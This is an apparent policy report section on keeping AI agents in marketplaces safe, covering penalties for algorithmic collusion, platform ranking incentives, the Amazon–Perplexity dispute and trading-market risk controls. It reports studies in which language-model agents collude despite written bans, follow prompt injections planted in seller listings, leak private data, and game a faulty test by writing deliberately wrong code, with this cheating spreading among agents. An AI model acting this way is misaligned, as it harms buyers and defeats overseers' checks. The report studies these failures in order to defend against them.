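*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) draws on an older literature about rules for software agents, which calls the first approach "regimentation" and the second "enforcement". "Blocking" and "penalties" are clearer names here, because this report uses "enforcement point" to mean a point that blocks.

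A penalty deters a party that cares only about profit if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that the platform detects the violation and acts, S is the cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the gain from breaking the rule. If two sellers each gain $100 a day by not competing, and the marketplace has a one-in-five chance of catching them on any day, the penalty must cost each of them at least $500. If the chance falls to one in fifty, the penalty has to rise to $5,000.

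Blocking an action is appropriate when the harm would be irreversible and software can recognise the forbidden act in time. For example, a platform should block a traffic signal controller from showing green to two conflicting streams of traffic, because a fine can't undo a crash. Penalties are appropriate for patterns that emerge over many actions, and for cases where the evidence is at first too weak to justify stopping a sale but becomes convincing over a month.

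Penalties also work only if the offender has something to lose. Suspending a seller has little effect if the seller can open a new account for free, so the platform has to identify agents and their operators when it admits them. Requiring a deposit would also give them something to lose. An attacker who hijacks someone else's agent won't pay the fine, so the platform has to block that attacker's actions instead.

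### An experiment with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties in a simulated Cournot market, a standard economic model of competition between a few firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Their experiment repeats a 2024 one by Lin and colleagues, which had two firms and two products. Each product's price is $100 minus $0.50 for every unit the two firms make of it. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs.

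The competitive benchmark is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can earn more by changing its output alone. With these numbers, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, each product sells for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, buyers get fewer units, the price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800. The firms can arrive at this division without exchanging messages, because each can see what the other produced in earlier rounds.

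A language model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise the firm's long-run profit. It saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes for itself. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs under each of three regimes, giving 90 runs per regime.

The first regime had no rules. In the second, every prompt contained a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and stated that someone might be monitoring the firms. The third regime replaced this notice with penalties.

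Software with no language model in it checked the market's public data for suspicious patterns: firms changing their output together, firms' quantities staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, or a firm concentrating on one product. The software first warned a firm. If the pattern continued, it fined the firm 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend the firm for several rounds, forcing its output to zero. A firm that behaved better for two rounds earned a credit that could reduce a fine.

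Apart from suspensions, the software never changed the quantities a firm chose. Each round, it sent both firms their status, any penalties and the steps to recover. It could apply only penalties listed in a public file that it locked before the run, and it logged each penalty it applied.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in the competitive equilibrium.

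| Result over 90 runs | No rules | Written prohibition | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. With it, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

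The threat of a penalty alone was not enough to make firms comply. The software acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. A platform that copied this scheme should expect to keep imposing fines and handling the disputes they cause.

### What a two-firm market can show

The experiment gives good evidence that a prohibition in a prompt can fail when it conflicts with an agent's goal, and that outside rules can change agents' behaviour without access to their models. It gives much weaker evidence of how much penalties would reduce harm in a real marketplace.

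One reason is that the score and the fines rely on overlapping measures. The software penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the researchers then treated a drop in both as a drop in collusion. The notices also told firms to diversify, so a firm could lower its score just by following this advice, whether or not buyers were better off.

The score doesn't include prices. In the 2024 study, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Two such firms with opposite specialties would make 85 units of each product in total. That gives a price of $57.50, lower than the competitive $63, but the scoring system would still class this outcome as severe collusion. Profits fell by 16% under penalties compared with no rules, but the fines may account for some of that. Prices paid and units sold would be a better test.

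The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback. Firms under the third regime received regular updates and specific advice, while the written prohibition never changed. A fourth regime, with the same feedback but no fines, would show how much the fines mattered. The researchers had also tried several versions of the penalties before choosing one for the main runs.

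A real marketplace would have trouble setting the thresholds. The researchers knew both firms' costs and could calculate the competitive outcome, but a marketplace usually doesn't know its sellers' costs. Many honest sellers also specialise, and a shop that sells only nitrile gloves may simply be good at making them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and that markets with contracts, private information or more firms need further tests. The study also used small models from 2025. Newer models may be better at following a written prohibition, but they may also be better at avoiding detection.

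### When the platform profits from agents' weaknesses

In the Cournot experiment, the party imposing the penalties had no stake in the market, but a marketplace has one. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) examines what happens if a marketplace can profit from the mistakes of its customers' agents.

Affonso simulated one platform, six sellers and a shopping agent. The agent is a formula rather than a live language model. It scores products on quality and price, but also gives higher scores to those that are near the top of the list, have badges or have certain kinds of description. Affonso based the strength of these biases on earlier tests of real models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the listings 77% of the time.

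The platform could rank products by quality, by what sellers bid for a good position, or by a mix of the two. It could also award badges and display decoys, which are products meant to make another product look better. Sellers could change their bids and write more manipulative descriptions. Both sides learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating.

When both the platform and the sellers learned, consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) fell by 37.1% compared with a market that ranked by quality and had honest sellers. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking by quality, it rose by 9.6%, because the better sellers had more money to spend on their descriptions. These two effects add up to a fall of only 17.4%, so the platform and the sellers did far more damage together.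 Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion because they are at different levels of the market and never make an agreement.

The platform's ranking rule determined whether the sellers' tactics hurt buyers. In runs with a fixed ranking rule, they did so only when the ranking depended entirely on bids. This complicates the division of responsibility in the table above, which makes the platform responsible for honest listings even though it may earn more when an agent chooses badly.

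The size of the effect depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Affonso's platform earns money only from the winning seller's bid and nothing from satisfied customers who come back. The shopping agent also has no other marketplace to use. A platform that takes a commission, pays for returns and competes with other stores has more reason to rank by quality. The simulation shows how platforms and sellers could come to exploit agents, but it doesn't show that real ones do so to this extent.

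One answer is to improve the agents. When Affonso removed their biases, the extra damage from the two sides learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Having people override half of the agent's choices was less effective, leaving a 15.1% loss. For platforms, Affonso suggests liability for layouts that exploit agents, and rules that stop one company from running a marketplace, setting its rankings and controlling a shopping agent at the same time. A smaller step would let outside auditors test whether the ranking treats agents and people alike.

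### Excluding unsafe agents and excluding rivals

A platform that can refuse unsafe agents can also refuse competitors' agents and call them unsafe. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how hard it can be to tell whether a platform is protecting safety or blocking a competitor. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Affonso notes that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which Amazon says 250 million customers have used.

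Amazon tried to block Comet's assistant with technical measures and a legal demand. When these failed, it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. The courts suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal, so it never took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

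On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The Comet browser runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken either law. It also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

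The court left open other claims, including tort claims, and said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity told the appeals court something that did not match what its own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The lawsuit was then continuing with no injunction in force. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers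 contacted Amazon's directly, the reasoning of the August ruling may no longer protect Perplexity.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) welcomed the August decision and argued that large companies too often use the hacking law to bully newcomers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the injunction "would impair consumer choice". Still, Amazon's objection isn't necessarily a pretext, because screenshots from inside a customer's account may contain private information, and a store has good reason to care where they go. Constantin reports that Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse, while Walmart lets customers shop with it, according to the PYMNTS report on Walmart's gateway. That difference alone doesn't show whether Amazon is being careful or protecting Rufus.

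Platforms should keep the power to exclude agents, but their use of it should be easier to check. A platform that must admit every agent can't enforce its other rules on any of them. To make exclusion easier to check, a platform could publish its safety requirements, apply them to its own agents, give reasons for each refusal and let an outside body hear appeals. It could also restrict an agent instead of banning it. For example, an agent that hasn't yet passed the tests could search and fill a basket but leave the customer to place the order.

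The August ruling may make complete mediation harder in the meantime. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid connecting their own servers directly to the sites their agents use. An agent without a platform's approval is therefore legally safer inside the user's browser, where the platform will also have the most trouble telling it apart from a person.

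## What agents and their operators must do themselves

Even if a marketplace checks every order perfectly, the agent must still do what its user meant, refuse harmful tasks, keep private data private, resist manipulation by other agents, and act safely when the platform makes a mistake. Developers and operators share responsibility for these jobs, and both have to test whether the agent does them.

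### Doing what the user meant

Suppose a user asks for a New York hotel room under $400. Dozens of rooms qualify, and a booking site has no reason to reject any of them. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 booking tasks, using 179 real hotels. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and Phi-4 Mini at $393. For a room at about $250 a night, GPT-5.4's choices implied that an extra point on the ten-point review scale was worth $107, while those of GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, implied $500. These amounts depend on how the test presents the options, but the models' order stayed the same when Kireyev changed the format. An operator that switches to a smaller model to save money may therefore change what its users buy, even if it keeps the same instructions.

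A developer can train a model to weigh options consistently, but the model cannot know whether a particular user cares more about price or comfort. The operator can ask the user once and include the answer in every task, or set the agent to stop and ask when a request is too vague. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80. Some teams had their agents pause rather than guess when the agents lacked necessary knowledge, and about 84% of the survey respondents who rated this practice called it effective. To test an agent's choices, an operator can use Kireyev's method of repeating each task with the options in a different order.

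Operators can also cause failures through the targets they set. In *BazaarBench*, each of five models took control of 20 of the 100 agents in a market for a further seven simulated days. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, 71 times in total. The attempts rose to 107 when the researchers told the agents to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three, although the new instructions did not require breaking any rules. Operators should test their agents with the quotas and deadlines the agents will face in use.

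### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace*, from October 2025, simulates whole purchases with synthetic customers and businesses. In its restaurant version, up to 100 customers each have an assistant agent, and up to 300 restaurants each have a service agent. An assistant has its customer's request but no information about which restaurants can fill it or at what price. The service agents have their own menus but not the customers' budgets. The assistant searches a directory, exchanges messages with restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. A second version replaces the restaurants with contractors.

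The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

U = V × F − P

V is the value of a correct order to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. P is the price paid. If a meal costs $20 on average, a correct order at $18 gives a utility of $22. An $18 order from a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted gives −$18. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities.

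When the search always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when the agents wrote their own queries for an ordinary keyword search. The stronger models still did better than choosing at random among restaurants with the right menu, or choosing the cheapest of them without checking amenities.

As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft, whose researchers led the project, reports that welfare with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600 units. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may be a poor guide to how it performs with more.

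Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but gained nothing from it. The researchers suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the agent's context and make a poor offer more likely to arrive early.

An early poor offer matters because the agents usually didn't wait for a better one. They took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely took the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but some of their results fall outside that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

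These rates measure how often the first offer won, not how much better the later offers were, so we can't tell from them how much users lost. The effect on businesses is easier to predict. A restaurant dealing with agents that favor the first offer gains more from replying a second sooner than from improving its food.

### Manipulation by other agents

The same researchers let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some of it resembled advertising aimed at people, with fake awards, invented reviews and warnings of food poisoning at competitors. The rest consisted of prompt injections, which imitate instructions to the agent. A basic one was an order to always choose a certain restaurant. A stronger one was an emergency notice claiming that the FBI was investigating the other restaurants.

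Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injections often redirected all payments from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also increased payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best but was one of the models most prone to taking the first offer, so a good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of how a model will do on the other.

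Measuring the effect of subtler marketing requires a more sensitive method. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses the effect of a marketing cue as the price premium it can offset. For example, if an agent chooses gloves with a "bestseller" label at $52 as often as the same gloves without the label at $50, the label is worth $2 to the seller. The models' responses didn't fully match people's, so an operator can't assume that an agent will be swayed only by tricks that work on the operator's customers.

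Developers can train agents to resist manipulation by using adversarial examples, as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote this guidance with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance also advises developers to let agents learn the consequences of their actions in simulations, where mistakes do no real harm, to filter out injected instructions, and to set a clear order of priority among the texts in a prompt. An operator can then test the whole system by planting injected instructions in a mock seller's listings and messages.

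### Which faults a market rule can offset

The market could reduce several of these faults without changing any agent. For instance, it could hold all offers for a minute and release them together in random order, so that a fast reply brings no advantage. An operator could get a similar effect with software that refuses to pay until three offers have arrived or a minute has passed, though neither measure makes the model compare the offers well. The operator's software works on every marketplace the agent uses, but a delay set by the market also protects buyers there whose operators are careless.

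| Fault | What the agent's side must do | What a market rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first offer | Compare several offers before paying | Release offers together in random order |
| Choosing badly from long lists | Narrow the search and check each requirement | Return fewer, better matches |
| Buying something without a required feature | Compare the order with the request | List features in standard fields |
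| Believing false credentials | Give no weight to claims it can't check | Verify credentials and mark the genuine ones |
| Obeying text in a listing | Treat text from other parties only as information | Remove text that imitates instructions |
| Promising one item twice | Keep track of existing promises | Reserve an item when the seller accepts an offer |

Some of these rules have drawbacks. A shorter list gives the platform's ranking more influence, and in Affonso's simulation a platform that learned to profit from its ranking left buyers worse off. Random order doesn't help a model that always or nearly always picks the top item, because its purchase then depends on chance. Kireyev found five such models among the 28, all small, which chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time. An operator should not let a model like that buy anything, whatever the market's rules.

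### Do newer models still take the first offer?

Nobody appears to have repeated the first-offer experiment on 2026 models. The other 23 models in Kireyev's test responded to the hotels' features, but that test varied the order of a list, not when offers arrived. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports a strong bias towards the first option. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a simulated market in which the first offer influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side, who were under no pressure to match it.

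Training can reduce the fault. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the seller's agent immediately settled on the buyer who had bid $10.50 and whose budget was $25.40. It never approached one of the other buyers, who could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent first quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three. One example doesn't show how often the training works, but it suggests that the fault isn't permanent. Until a developer can demonstrate a fix, operators should hold payments until several offers arrive.

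### Harmful tasks and private data

*BazaarBench* also tested agents told to extract money from other traders, for example by listing items they didn't own. The platform recorded such listings but didn't block them, so much of the protection depended on agents refusing to comply. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals went through with an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than claimed. That share rose to 33.4% under the harmful instructions. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but for GPT-5.5 only from 13.1% to 16.2%.

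Refusal depends heavily on the developer, because the person who gives a harmful instruction may also be the operator. A company that runs agents for the public can add its own filters and close the accounts of customers who misuse the agents. Tests of refusal should also include ordinary instructions for comparison. GPT-5.4-mini tried to list 22 items it didn't own under ordinary instructions and 22 under harmful ones. Its score hardly changed, but that does not show that it refused the harmful instructions.

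Inspection by buyers could remove most of the extra profit from harmful instructions. The tested agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 under harmful ones. When the researchers recalculated these figures assuming that any buyer who inspected an item would notice a problem and refuse to buy, the averages fell to $17.65 and $18.18. Real inspections miss some problems, so the true effect would be smaller.

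Agents leaked private data even though they were instructed to protect it. All five models tried to share personal details, move a conversation or payment off the platform, or send photos without the available privacy option. GPT-5.5 made 291 such attempts under ordinary instructions, but only five led to an outcome such as another trader receiving a photo showing a house number. GPT-5.4-mini made 267 attempts, and 116 led to such an outcome.

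A developer can train a model to recognise requests for personal details, but the operator has more reliable options. The operator's software can switch on the privacy option for every photo instead of leaving that choice to the model. It can also withhold data the task doesn't require. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar agent that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. To test for leaks, an operator could put a made-up phone number among the agent's data and search the agent's outgoing messages for that number.

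### When the platform's check is wrong

Suppose a marketplace's delivery form rejects a clinic's correct address because the street is new. An agent could place the order by entering a false address that the form accepts. It should instead stop and report the fault, because the platform has no other way to learn that its check is wrong.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of situation with programming problems. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. One test for each problem expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or reporting the faulty test, or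 it could cheat by writing a program that deliberately produced the wrong answer.

The study included 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record of each teammate's code from the previous round. The record marked code that passed the tests as accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of these agents cheated.

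Much of this increase came from the instructions rather than from teammates. The team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it, and with an empty record, cheated in 4 of 68. An operator that tells its agents how a platform's check works may encourage them to aim for passing the check.

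Once an accepted cheat appeared in a team's record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment controlled the number of accepted cheats and used three models:

| Model | None in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. The record still showed them a method that passed the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, while 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

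Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but was 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings. On the networks' second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

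Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that a model can behave safely in this situation. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so developers can't assume that one good result will carry over to another model or task.

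Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the experiments don't measure how often cheating spreads among agents at work. However, they show that a model can behave well when tested alone and badly in a group, with the same training and the same rule in its instructions. Developers and operators should therefore also test agents in groups where some of the other agents misbehave. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends evaluating agents with and without other agents present.

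Starting a new session for each task also looks like a worthwhile way for operators to limit the spread of cheating. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The platform can help by checking work with hidden tests before accepting it, as Vaid suggests.

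### Limits below the prompt

A limit written only in an agent's prompt may not hold, as happened with the ban on collusion in the Cournot experiment. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues about agents that bypassed restrictions to finish a task, and others that lost their instructions when their context held too much text. Some teams knew about such risks but left out safeguards because they feared making their agents less effective.

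Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing high-risk limits "below the prompt layer". Ordinary software intercepts the agent's tool calls, restricts its access, runs it in an isolated environment and requires a person to authorise dangerous actions. These limits still apply if the model misinterprets or loses its instructions. About 81% of the survey respondents who rated this practice considered it effective. The respondents build programming agents, but an agent that buys gloves can lose its instructions in the same way. Most of the interviewees worked for large technology companies, and the study didn't measure how many accidents such limits prevent.

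The same study found that a developer's update to a model can change an agent's behaviour even when the operator has changed nothing. Operators should repeat their tests after each update. Limits enforced by separate software still apply in the meantime.

Under the joint guidance from the cyber agencies, an operator's first duty is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's authority. The guidance recommends temporary credentials for important actions. It also recommends checking the agent's identity and permissions at each request, because a check made only when the agent starts can be out of date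 by the time it makes a payment.

The second duty is to require human approval for actions that could do serious damage or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need it. A clinic's operator might let the agent spend up to $500 with three known suppliers, but require the manager's approval for a larger order, a new supplier or a new delivery address. The threshold should be low enough to catch costly mistakes, for which the operator may also be liable, but not so low that the manager gets too many requests and stops reading each one.

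The agencies also tell operators to log the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls, decisions and permission changes. The agent should not be able to alter these logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies acknowledge that such logs can become huge and repetitive. For a glove order, a useful record would include the manager's request, the offers the agent saw, the one it chose and any approval it received.

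The guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and that they start with little autonomy and extend it gradually. The limit on sensitive data is stricter than current practice, since many shopping agents already handle payment details and home addresses. The guidance gives no measurements of how much its recommendations reduce harm. It also says an agent should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, which is a sensible default on any platform. However, a car in the middle of a junction can't wait for an answer, so its operator has to program a safe response in advance.

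## Limits at several layers in electronic trading

Software has placed orders on stock markets for decades without a person approving each one, and regulators have had to decide who must stop it when it goes wrong. A trading firm runs an algorithm that chooses what to buy or sell, or that splits a large order into small ones. A broker that is a member of the exchange passes the orders to the exchange, which matches buyers with sellers. The algorithm corresponds to an agent, the trading firm to its operator, and the exchange to the platform. The broker is a gatekeeper between the trading firm and the exchange, and most platforms for AI agents have no equivalent. A large firm can be its own broker, as Knight Capital and Citigroup were in the two accidents below.

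### Controls at each layer

The simplest controls check one order at a time. A price collar rejects an order whose price is too far from the market price, and a maximum order size rejects an order for too many shares or too much money.

Other controls keep a running total. A credit limit caps a customer's trading through a broker, and a capital threshold caps the broker's own trading. A throttle limits how many messages a firm can send in a given time, or how often an algorithm can repeat the same action. A kill switch cancels every order that hasn't yet gone through.

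An exchange can also restrict all traders at once. Price bands prevent trades too far from a stock's recent average price. Exchanges can pause trading in a single stock, as they did under a 2010 American pilot scheme when its price moved 10% within five minutes. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, trading in all American shares normally stops for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Halts give people time to find the fault, but they also stop traders who did nothing wrong.

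| Layer | Main controls | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Limits on each order and each algorithm's total position, kill switch | What the algorithm is for and what it has already traded |
| Broker | Credit limits, order-size and price limits, checks for duplicates | The customer's finances and all the orders it sends through this broker |
| Exchange | Price collars, maximum order sizes, limits on order rates, halts | Everyone's orders on this exchange, but not the reasons for them |

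### Why American brokers must control the limits themselves

Some American brokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier, the code that shows which member an order comes from, without passing them through the broker's systems. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but sometimes had only the customer's assurance that suitable controls existed. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, compared this to lending a car to an unlicensed friend and letting him drive alone. The SEC (2010) banned the practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

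The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that exceed price or size limits or look like duplicates. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

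The broker needs exclusive control over a customer's credit limit because the limit doesn't constrain a customer who can raise it during a bad trading day. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirm that only the broker may adjust the limit during the day. A broker may use software from an exchange or another company for its checks, but the supplier must be independent of the customer. The broker must also investigate whether the software works instead of relying on the supplier's assurances.

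The rule's one exception lets a broker assign specific regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and has better access to the final customer. The first broker remains responsible for the result.

The broker does well on the four tests for placing a safety property. It can check orders before they reach the market, and customers can't bypass it without finding another member of the exchange. It can investigate a customer's finances and usual trading, and the SEC's staff expect it to base that customer's credit limit on both. It also has an incentive to act, because its own money is at risk.

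A broker can also add up a customer's orders across several exchanges, which no single exchange can do because it has only the orders sent to it. SEC staff note that a broker with a separate checking tool for each exchange has to coordinate those tools. Otherwise, a customer with a $10 million limit on each of five exchanges could reach a total of $50 million.

### Duties on firms and exchanges in Europe

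The European Union wrote separate rules for trading firms and trading venues, which include exchanges. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, covers the firms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, or RTS 7, covers the venues.

The two overlap on purpose. Both require price collars and maximum order values and volumes, so an order must pass the firm's limits and then the venue's. If a client trades through a broker's connection, RTS 6 also requires the order to pass the broker's controls, which must be "separate and distinct" from the client's.

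Some other duties belong only to the trading firm. Before using an algorithm, the firm must limit how many different securities the algorithm can trade, how large its orders and positions can be, and how many venues it can use. The firm must have a kill switch and be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client behind it. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

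Under RTS 7, a venue must vet its members before admitting them and reassess them every year. It must limit how many orders each member sends per second and keep automatic halts or similar constraints ready throughout trading hours. It must also be able to suspend a member and cancel its outstanding orders.

Venues do take their members' word on testing. Members must certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid disorderly trading, but the venue doesn't have to check that the tests were adequate. This is easier to accept than the old American practice because the venue still applies its own limits and can halt trading.

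Venues must publish their policies on halts and order rates but can keep the exact settings secret. Secret settings should make it harder for traders to stay just below a threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues feared that firms in their simulated market might do this.

Both sets of rules allow exceptions for unusually large orders. Within a firm, risk management staff must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, for one specific trade only.

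### Knight Capital, 2012

The broker Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's order router failed on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The router received customers' orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the market. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test Power Peg again.

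In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, reusing the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, the setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for customer orders it had already filled. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

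In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million.

| Layer | Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Systems before the router | Checks for mistaken customer orders | The 212 orders were genuine |
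| Router | A limit on prices | It didn't cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, as these were |
| Router | No comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones | The check didn't exist |
| Knight's accounts | A $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | It wasn't connected to order entry |
| Knight as a whole | No automatic capital threshold | The check didn't exist |
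| Staff | A screen showing positions | It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |

The missing firm-level control would have made the biggest difference. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that pace, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in about a second, even if nobody at Knight understood the fault. Senior staff noticed the positions building up soon after the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account mixed trades from several sources.

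Knight also had an earlier warning. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

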